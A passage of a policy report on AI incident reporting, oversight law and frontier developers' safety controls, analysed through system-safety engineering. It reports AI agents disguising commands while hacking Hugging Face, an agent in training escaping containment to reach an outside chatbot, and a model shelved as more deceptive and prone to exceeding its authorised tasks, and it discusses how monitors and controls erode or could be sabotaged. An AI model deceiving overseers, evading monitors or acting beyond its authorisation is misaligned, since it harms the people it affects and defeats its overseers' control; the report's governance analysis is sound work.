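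The remaining kind, which fits more closely, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their commands, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception arguably does not apply. Whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgment. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published its evidence about the disguised commands.

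The officials' reading is defensible. The main problem is the definition, which in most cases requires serious harm to have occurred. Under a similar rule, the United crew that nearly hit the mountain in 1974 would have had no incident to report.

The law also leaves developers to judge first whether they must report an incident. Violations can cost a large developer up to $1 million each, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but the state can hardly penalise a failure to report an incident it doesn't know about. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These assessments need not mention incidents that have occurred.

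Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked the state to strengthen it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits, though an audit does not replace an investigation of a particular failure.

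OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. California's law does not require an inquiry either. Lawmakers have so far treated reporting as a way for officials to find out about harm, and have left explaining it to the company that caused it.

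### Proposals for an independent investigator

GovAI recommends extending the duty to report to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That change alone would have covered the Hugging Face breach. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must keep. Airlines, for comparison, may not clear away wreckage before investigators arrive. The July events show why rules on data matter. When OpenAI rebuilt its server, it erased the agents' first message board, along with a record of how the behaviour had developed since May.

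GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it, plans to correct failures with checks that companies carry them out, and a trial of "safe harbour" arrangements that would encourage early, candid reports. A safe harbour resembles the waiver for pilots and needs the same limits. A company that reports a near miss within days might avoid a fine for it, but people harmed by an incident should keep their right to sue.

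*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are no working criteria for deciding when an incident is serious enough to go beyond national authorities, and proposes a common framework. Such criteria are already needed. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

The most ambitious response would be a standing board for AI accidents, modelled on the NTSB, but there are good arguments against one. AI incidents vary much more than air crashes, and the NTSB investigated the Williston and Tempe crashes without a special board. Hospitals and banks also have their own regulators. Most of the people best able to investigate a leading AI company work for one, so a board would have to recruit from the firms it examines or depend on them for help, as METR did.

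A board might also be too slow. The NTSB took 16 months to report on Williston and 20 on Tempe, by which time an AI developer would have replaced its models several times. OpenAI and METR published about six weeks after the attack. Companies that now invite outsiders in might also deal with them through lawyers instead if the outsiders had legal powers.

These objections are weaker when the accident happens inside an AI company, because no transport or health regulator covers it. Speed is a manageable problem, since the NTSB issues preliminary findings early and published its first report on Tempe after about two months. Losing voluntary cooperation would be a real drawback, but at OpenAI that cooperation did not extend to the company's own decisions, which a board would most need to examine.

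A small permanent office would avoid much of the expense. It could order a company to preserve its records, bring in experts for each case, publish recommendations and track the replies. It would need to be backed by law. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major hacking incidents. Its members came from government and industry, served part-time and had no power to demand evidence. The board's 2024 report severely criticised Microsoft's security culture after Chinese hackers had broken into officials' email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

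## Which recommendations regulators have adopted

Governments have followed some of the five recommendations much further than others. Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, and from December 2027 the European Union will require suppliers of high-risk systems to look for risks and design them out. Official texts mostly just encourage the other three recommendations. Most of the provisions closest to the recommendations are in three documents: the EU AI Act; the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to show developers of the most capable models how to comply with the Act; and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance from the American government's standards institute.

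| Recommendation | Closest official text | Operative words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the whole system | NIST's framework | Treats AI as a "socio-technical system", in the OECD's summary | Acknowledged |
| Analyse hazards early and design them out | EU AI Act, Article 9 | "elimination or reduction of risks" through "adequate design and development" | Required from December 2027 |
| Give affected people a role in feedback | Code of Practice | "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" | Acknowledged, as one of eleven examples |
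| Give safety staff the power to stop work | Code of Practice | Developers "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | Acknowledged, but the company decides what is acceptable |
| Report and investigate incidents | EU AI Act, Article 55, and American state laws | "without undue delay" | Reporting is required, and OpenAI has done it at least once. Independent investigation is not required |

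### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the AI Act comes closer to a hazard analysis than any other binding text. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as a tool for deciding on benefits, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns once the system is running, and adopt measures against the risks.

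Under Article 9, the provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then controls the risks it can't eliminate, and finally gives information and sometimes training to the organisations that use the system. This is a shorter version of the safety engineers' order of remedies. However, engineers rank eliminating a hazard above reducing it, and Article 9 ranks the two equally. The supplier of the invented benefits agency's tool could therefore reduce the number of false flags without changing the link between a flag and a reclaim.

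Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably deal with through design or technical information. Leveson draws the system boundary by a similar rule, but she also wanted a second analysis of the larger system. The provider's duty does not cover the agency's staff shortages or its rule that thirty days of silence counts as an admission. The agency could examine both in the rights assessment that Article 27 requires.

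Other phrases in Article 9 treat safety as reliability. Providers must test that a system performs "consistently" for its intended purpose, against "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment. A stricter earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible.

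These duties do not bind anyone yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the July 2026 amendments postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring or policing. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready. Leveson had warned in *Engineering a Safer World* that standards can take years to develop and so fall behind the technology.

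Member states were supposed to designate their supervisors by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a limited number of countries, including Italy and Ireland, had notified the Commission of their contact points by the summer of 2026.

The amended law conflicts with the main lesson of system safety, that safety depends on where and how a design is used as well as on the design itself. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline may go on selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. But Boeing's subsystem had worked well on a tanker before a different version of it went into the 737 MAX, and the car rental company's anti-theft device was harmless until someone drove onto a ferry. Similarly, an old fraud tool moved to a new agency with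 different records and fewer caseworkers becomes part of a new system whose hazards nobody has analysed.

The other detail is the definition of a "safety component", the kind of part that brings a product under the high-risk rules. According to Cooley, a function that only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as one if its failure or malfunction would pose no risk to health or safety. This test would work for a brake, but it does not address functions that do harm while working as designed, as the protective equipment at Moerdijk did.

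### Human oversight and monitoring

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, override its output and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Of the four things a controller needs, Article 14 leaves out only the goal. A caseworker could have all of these abilities and still have a strong reason not to use them if her manager counts only the money she recovers.

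Article 14 does not cover workload either. If the benefits agency kept only one of its three caseworkers, she would have about 16 minutes for each flag instead of 48, but the compliance of the supplier's software with the article would not change.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A warning about bias would have done little to help the operators of the Therac-25, because the console would still have let them confirm the settings with one key. The July amendments also weakened a more general duty. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to support the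 development of that understanding, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level of it.

One provision reads like a constraint from a good hazard analysis. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule specifies the dangerous action, the condition for taking it and who must meet that condition. It also follows Leveson's advice that a command that increases a hazard should need more than one input. However, EU or national law may waive the two checks as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

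Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems, and Recital 155, part of the Act's preamble, adds other devices and software. Neither includes interactions with the people who work with the system, such as a doctor who might misunderstand a sepsis alarm. The data may come from the organisations that use a system or from "other sources", so a provider can comply without hearing from anyone the system has harmed. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

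### The Code of Practice

Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers can choose to comply by signing the Code's Safety and Security chapter and carrying out its measures. Those that don't sign must still meet the duty by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may also shape expectations of AI developers outside Europe.

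A "systemic" risk here is one that comes from the most advanced models and can spread widely through the EU's market and society, a meaning that has little to do with systems analysis. Every signatory must assess four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Companies must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. An outside body has therefore chosen some of the losses, as Mulligan and her co-authors' argument about AI companies' lack of independence implies it should.

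The chapter's preamble states that it applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", although developers should consider the surrounding system's architecture, software and available computing power where they can reasonably foresee them. This list does not include people, but an appendix lists the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the social environment among the possible sources of risk. A developer could use that appendix to justify a much wider analysis, but could also address each item in a single sentence.

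The Code does not name any system-theoretic method, and it neither prevents companies from using STPA nor encourages them to. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that current risk management for frontier AI barely addresses problems such as policy drift, reviewers trusting AI-written code too readily, and eroding oversight. The AI Office could change this without new legislation by explaining which methods it regards as state of the art for risks that arise inside a company.

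Dobbe complained in February 2025 that the Code's drafters had divided technical and non-technical measures among separate working groups. The final text puts both in one chapter but keeps them in separate commitments. Nearly all of its eight examples of safety mitigations are changes to the model or to the software around it, such as filtering training data or monitoring outputs. The text covers the people who run the model three commitments later, under responsibility and culture.

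That later commitment has the most useful material on the power to stop work. The executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research or product development, and the company must give the people who manage risk suitable staff, money and computing power. Testers should normally have at least 20 business days, which would help reduce the haste that Kroll and colleagues describe. The Code softens these terms with words such as "appropriate", and companies may show in other ways that they have divided responsibilities clearly.

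The rule on releases is stricter. A signatory "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the company defines the levels of risk, does much of the testing and makes the decision. Independent evaluators must usually take part, though their findings do not bind the company. The Code does not give the executive who monitors risk a veto.

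The company must also send the AI Office a report that explains why it went ahead and describes the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. This is one of the Code's best provisions, because these conditions could supply leading indicators. For example, a developer that relies on staff reading every alert from an AI agent could set a limit on unread alerts and tell the AI Office when the backlog exceeds that limit.

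The Code takes a more old-fashioned approach to accidents. Signatories must report the "chain of events" behind a serious incident and provide a "root cause analysis", two ideas that Dobbe, following Leveson, considers misleading. But they must also record the factors that contributed to the model's output and consider near misses when they reassess a model, so a good investigator could work within these terms.

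### American frameworks, audits and the White House Accord

In the United States, the broadest official guidance is voluntary. NIST's framework has four functions, "govern, map, measure, and manage", and the OECD notes that it treats AI risks as more than a matter of technical performance. This is in line with the first recommendation, to include people when defining the system. However, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions under the four functions are not a checklist or necessarily a sequence. That makes the framework easy to adapt, but order matters in system safety because an analyst who measures a model before deciding what the system includes may measure the wrong thing.

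NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In STPA's terms, the government is shortening the list of losses. Companies may still consider the deleted subjects, but a supplier that ignores discrimination will be able to point out that the official guidance does not mention it.

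State laws are binding but narrower. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, the state lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report describes several basic questions as still open a year after the law passed, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Some of its contributors have since joined AI companies that the law covers or the state office that receives incident reports.

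New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027, and the trade publication The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened registration. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits of large frontier developers, the first such state requirement according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Whether those audits improve safety will depend on what the auditors check. A developer that writes its own framework sets much of the standard it is audited against, so it can pass by committing to little. An auditor who mainly confirms that the right documents exist, as the inspectors at Moerdijk did, will learn less than one who picks one release and follows up on the objections staff raised to it.

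The federal government has preferred agreements to laws. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

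The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts in January will have to use the company's own policies or wait for the standards. The Accord acknowledges the need for safety staff and outside checks, but the announced terms do not give safety teams the power to stop a release, and the deadlines are not legally binding.

### Technical standards

Governments can make system safety binding through defence contracts, without passing a law for each technology. The American military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, binds a contractor when the contract includes it. It also classifies software by how much control it has over a hazard, from software that acts on its own to software that has no effect on safety. Accuracy scores do not measure this control, since the same fraud tool can advise a caseworker or start a reclaim by itself. Any agency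 that buys AI could require the same classification in its contracts.

The main international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, including assessments of its effects on individuals and society. Auditors can certify a company against the standard, but the certificate covers the company's management process and does not establish that a particular system is safe for a particular use.

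Europe's own standards for high-risk AI will matter more, because a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Dobbe cites research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which found that the technology industry dominates the bodies writing the standards. He also argues that product standards concentrate on technical measures and will never be enough for safety management, so authorities should prepare to add rules of their own.

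### Influence and resemblance

These texts resemble system safety in many places, mostly for reasons other than direct influence. The AI Act inherited the order of remedies in Article 9 from product-safety law. The order closely follows the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which lists safe design, then protective measures, then information and training. Engineers in several industries reached similar conclusions about hazards, and an official can copy one tradition without knowing another. Evidence of direct influence would be a citation, a distinctive term used in the discipline's own sense, or a requirement to use one of its methods.

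The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 meets the second of these tests. Its definition of system safety includes "organisational structures, and human factors" and is close to Leveson's. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, also chaired the Code of Practice's working group on technical risk mitigation, so the idea could easily have reached European rules. But the Code, published less than six months later, includes no system-theoretic method. System safety therefore influenced the report's vocabulary, but there is no sign that this changed what developers have to do.

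The best evidence that system safety has influenced a government's own work comes from Britain. In a 2026 essay on Leveson's book, a former member of staff at the UK AI Security Institute recalls that in 2024 the team used her generic diagram of a safety control structure as a "starting seed" for some of its modelling of loss of control. The essay applies the method to AI by examining how each controller, whether a company, a regulator or the public, senses what is happening, understands it, decides and acts. Falsified logs would impair what a company can sense, and lobbying could distort a regulator's understanding or decisions.

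The essay also notes that AI differs from most of the systems Leveson studied because a capable agent can act on the controllers above it, for instance by sabotaging research or influencing politicians. One breach may therefore weaken the controls that would have caught the next. Automating research could have the same effect without any hostile act, since a laboratory with fewer human staff has fewer potential whistleblowers. One person's recollection, which is not an official statement, shows that a government team found the method useful enough to start with, but it does not link the modelling to any British rule.

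Dutch oversight of algorithms offers less evidence of adoption. Dobbe and his colleagues have analysed Dutch systems with STPA, but they brought the method to the city they call De Gemeente after it had compiled its register and completed its rights assessment. The court that ruled against SyRI relied on human rights law. So far, Dutch public scandals have influenced system safety research, which uses them as cases, more than the research has influenced Dutch oversight.

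The American military standard has the clearest link to system safety, because safety engineers wrote its predecessors for missiles and aircraft. Governments already have rules based on this discipline, but they have seldom extended them from defence to the agencies that regulate AI.

### Regulating before the harm

Critics of these laws argue that governments should wait for evidence of harm. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous chartered engineer, gives several reasons. Governments can turn a plausible worry into a rule before anyone knows how the harm would happen or how large it would be. The rule then restricts the experiments that would settle the question, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify it. Engineers build around the rule, and their designs may be harder to undo than the law. The rule can also protect established companies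 from new competitors, and officials can feel that they have dealt with a problem while more ordinary harms continue.

The essay accepts engineering rules that have "a credible technical basis", and a hazard analysis can provide one. Before any eviction happens, an analyst can trace how software that reclaims money based on an untested flag could cause one, and a critic can dispute any step. Unlike a rule that dictates a technical solution, a rule that requires such an analysis also leaves the company free to choose its design.

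The essay's own proposal also overlaps with the third and fifth system safety recommendations. It calls for an observatory that collects reports of incidents and near misses, hears from affected people and has a direct route to bodies that can change or restrict a system quickly. The disagreement is sharpest over losses that might come with little warning. The engineers who built Minuteman could not learn by trial and error, and neither can people trying to prevent a biological attack.

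Singer and his colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may expose people to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, since it makes companies disclose what they know. This is a good defence of reporting and disclosure rules, which restrict few experiments. The critics have a stronger case against the EU, which set duties for high-risk systems before the standards for meeting them existed and then had to postpone the duties.

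### Product safety and rights

Other critics agree with the AI Act about which harms to regulate but think it regulates them in the wrong way. The Act aims partly to protect fundamental rights, but Dobbe notes that its legal articles centre on product safety standards, and that many people fear a risk-based law cannot protect human rights effectively. Product safety allows some risk to remain, whereas a right belongs to each person. If the benefits agency's supplier cut the tool's error rate to 1 per cent, an inspector might accept the remaining risk, even though the tool would still wrongly flag 990 honest households.

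Dobbe replies that system safety is broader than product safety. Engineers have used its methods to promote fairness, privacy and access to services, because a loss can be anything that stakeholders refuse to accept. The agency must check the evidence and hear the household before it reclaims money, and this rule protects all 990, whatever the error rate. A standard for the tool alone could not protect them in this way, because the rule governs the agency.

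This answers the objection to the method but not the objection to relying on it alone. A hazard analysis protects a right only if someone lists its violation as a loss. If the agency leaves it off the list or ignores the result, the household has nothing to enforce. The opponents of SyRI, by contrast, could rely on the right to private life, which a court could enforce against the government.

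## Which recommendations AI developers have adopted

AI developers have acted most on recommendations about stopping work and reporting incidents, and least on those about hearing from the people their systems affect. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which tightened its controls and explained them in more detail after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic has let outsiders review its risk assessments. The table gives grades for what the two companies have promised and what they have done.

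| Recommendation | Promises | Practice | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the whole system | OpenAI plans for alignment to fail and surrounds the model with other safeguards | Both companies monitor how models behave when staff use them | Practised for the technology, much less for the organisation |
| Analyse hazards early and design them out | OpenAI wants structured safety documents before a frontier training run continues | OpenAI cut frontier training off from the internet, but only after the breach | Partly practised |
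| Give affected people a role in feedback | OpenAI counts users' reports among the ways it detects incidents | Users can send in forms and support tickets | Acknowledged, for users |
| Give safety staff the power to stop work | OpenAI expects staff to pause activity behind a severe alert that they cannot clear in 30 minutes | OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model | Practised, but executives keep the final decision on releases |
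| Report and investigate incidents | Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication | OpenAI published its account of the breach and let METR investigate | Practised, on the company's terms |

Google DeepMind has published similar commitments. These earn it a grade of acknowledged, but they are not evidence of practice.

### Promises in the safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks differ, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several features they share. One is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards against it are ready.

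Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The advisory group can therefore argue against a release, but the final decision belongs to executives who are also responsible for the company's products.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A tool that wrongly caused 10,000 families to lose their homes, one at a time, might not meet that description, because no single incident would be large enough.

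OpenAI records its reasons whenever it accepts a remaining risk, as the Code requires. After an incident, its investigators must determine "the root cause", though Dobbe warns that the search for one can end too early. OpenAI may learn of incidents from its own monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. Someone harmed without being a user, such as a tenant whose landlord relied on a chatbot, may have to interest a regulator or a journalist before OpenAI learns of the harm.

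### A developer reconstructed from public documents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Aurelio Carlucci and three co-authors, examines whether promises like these form a working control structure. It covers a generic developer's use of its own coding agents.

The researchers began with STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which engineers use when a system exists only as a written plan. The analyst asks who carries out each task in the plan, how that person learns whether it worked, and whether two controllers could work against each other. AI companies do not publish such a plan, so the researchers wrote one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on their models, California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. If no source identified who does a task, they recorded a gap instead of guessing.

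The analysis modeled the company as having 15 controllers, some human and some automated, and identified about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents describe the technical safeguards in detail, including the monitors that read what agents do, the staff who review code, and the sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach). Most of the open questions about these safeguards concerned quantity. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff reviewed roughly thirty summaries of agents' activity a week, but an outsider cannot tell whether that is enough.

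The documents are much vaguer about management. Four control actions had no named person or team behind them:

- keeping the rules on which internal resources a model may use up to date
- assessing the risk of a catastrophe from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model that staff no longer trust
- reporting incidents to the regulator

California law requires the second and fourth of these, so someone at each large developer presumably does them, but outsiders who want to check cannot find out whom to ask.

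Carlucci and colleagues also found that one executive may let staff use a model before its full audit is complete, but nobody is responsible for narrowing its use again. The contrast is less stark in their table, where the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding how far to scale up. Even so, the documents do not name anyone who must withdraw a model already in use if its safeguards prove weak. This reverses Leveson's advice to make commands that reduce a hazard easier to give than commands that increase it.

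### How safeguards weaken gradually

The researchers next used FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to look for accidents that can develop while every control works as designed. People's work varies from day to day, and analysts use the method to examine what happens when several of these ordinary variations coincide.

Suppose a company's reviewers have 3,000 minutes a day in total and agents submit 100 code changes a day, so each change gets 30 minutes. If the agents start submitting 300, each gets 10 minutes. Meanwhile, someone deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and teams collect exceptions to the sandbox rules to save time. Each decision is reasonable alone, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so the safeguards weaken together. A company that counts several safeguards may then have much less protection than it thinks.

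Three other patterns concern the agents more directly:

- *A new model arrives.* Staff calibrated the monitors to the old model, so the safeguards can become inadequate overnight.
- *The agents write the baseline.* As agents write more of the company's code and tests, reviewers increasingly judge new work against standards that earlier agents set.
- *The explanation comes with the code.* A reviewer who reads the agent's account of a change tends to confirm it, much as a caseworker who sees a fraud score first tends to agree with it.

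Careful reviewers are also vulnerable to the last of these, so they too should write down their own view of the code first.

### What the study can and cannot establish

Carlucci and colleagues had no inside data from any company. This matters most for FRAM, which requires analysts to watch how people actually work. They had only descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. They do not claim that safeguards have weakened in this way at any company, and they did not rank their findings because nobody outside the companies has the necessary data. They also assume that variation is innocent, so their method does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

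The researchers accept that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure from the same documents. They used language models to propose and group accident scenarios, then reviewed the output themselves. The list therefore works best as a set of questions to ask a real developer.

Some of the answers would help attackers, such as a list of current exceptions to the sandbox rules. The study therefore proposes that the public see only totals or redacted figures, while a government institute or contracted auditor sees the full data in confidence. Useful measures include the time between an alert and an intervention, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. These could serve as leading indicators, and a yearly description of the company's policies would not reveal them.

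### OpenAI's changes since the breach

OpenAI has since answered one of the study's questions, who may pause a model, at least during research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) makes OpenAI's safety, security and research teams responsible for applying the 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

OpenAI reported in March that it monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring left out the July cybersecurity test because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring uses about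 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

In August the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. This was costly and is good evidence that OpenAI can stop work on its own initiative, but the pause came after the breach, when the hazard was already public.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The move to internal use is a large step because the model can then access the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

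OpenAI concedes that research has not advanced far enough for it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it also uses isolation, monitoring, and filters that block dangerous requests and actions. This is close to Leveson's lesson that safety cannot rest on the reliability of one component. However, the same commercial pressure can weaken all these layers at once, as Carlucci and colleagues found in their invented company.

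### Safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, a safety engineering tool consisting of the structured arguments that McDermid and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

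Anthropic has gone further by building its argument about misalignment from eight numbered claims in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient. Critics can therefore dispute a particular claim without rejecting the whole report. Anthropic also lists ways it may be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

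The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Anthropic's model, Claude. The review may catch errors, but it is a weak independent check because a model with the problems being assessed would be a poor judge of them.

### What a 35-second halt is worth

One unsafe control action that Carlucci and colleagues identified is ordering an agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful. OpenAI has built a central system, called Control Room, to stop models faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down.

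But those 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act. Suppose a group of agents takes five actions a minute, roughly the rate of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitors and staff take all the time its August targets allow.

| Stage | Time | Agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors raise the alert | 30 minutes | 150 |
| Staff try to establish that it is a false alarm | 30 minutes | 150 |
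| Control Room halts the output | 35 seconds | 3 |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 303 |

An instant halt would prevent only the last three actions, while an alert after five minutes would prevent 125. Counting prevented actions also overstates the benefit of slow responses, because an agent may need only one action to copy a password.

A fast way to halt an agent matters far more when people know about a problem but cannot stop it. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only about two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the company's kill switch failed. At five actions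 a minute, the agent could have taken about 840 actions in those 168 minutes. If staff had ordered a halt when the person began checking, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the agent could have taken only about 93.

If monitors detect that a model in a research environment has reached the internet, OpenAI's system now stops the job without waiting for a human decision and pages security staff. The company could extend this to every severe alert, with staff checking after the job stops. In the example, this would prevent 150 of the 303 actions. If the monitors raised twenty false alarms a week and staff took half an hour to check each one, jobs would be interrupted for a total of ten hours a week.

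In the safety engineers' order of remedies, cutting frontier training off from the internet ranks above measures that shorten the response, because it removes a route to harm. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test that isolation, which is sensible after two escapes in three months.

### A safety finding that stopped a release

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at this level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI had already kept many Astra jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

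The company was also rewriting the framework. A company that can rewrite its rules when a model reaches the highest threshold has not bound itself very tightly. In this case, though, the changes it announced were stricter monitoring and isolation.

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

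This is the best public evidence that a safety finding can stop a release at a leading AI company. It does not show that safety staff could have stopped the release on their own, because executives may have agreed with them. Agreeing was also easier in the circumstances, because OpenAI had paused its most advanced training eight days earlier, its agents had attacked another company in July, and regulators and journalists were watching. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

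A harder test would come if safety staff considered a finding decisive and executives disagreed, at a time when the public was paying little attention and a competitor was about to release a better model. Outsiders would probably hear of such a case only if the staff won or someone resigned. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing each year how often the Safety Advisory Group advised against a release and how often the leadership overruled it.

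### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, as their best guess, Anthropic was right about its main point, that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models had been low in July.

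However, they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, so it should come with a leading indicator, such as a test result that would require the company to make its argument again.

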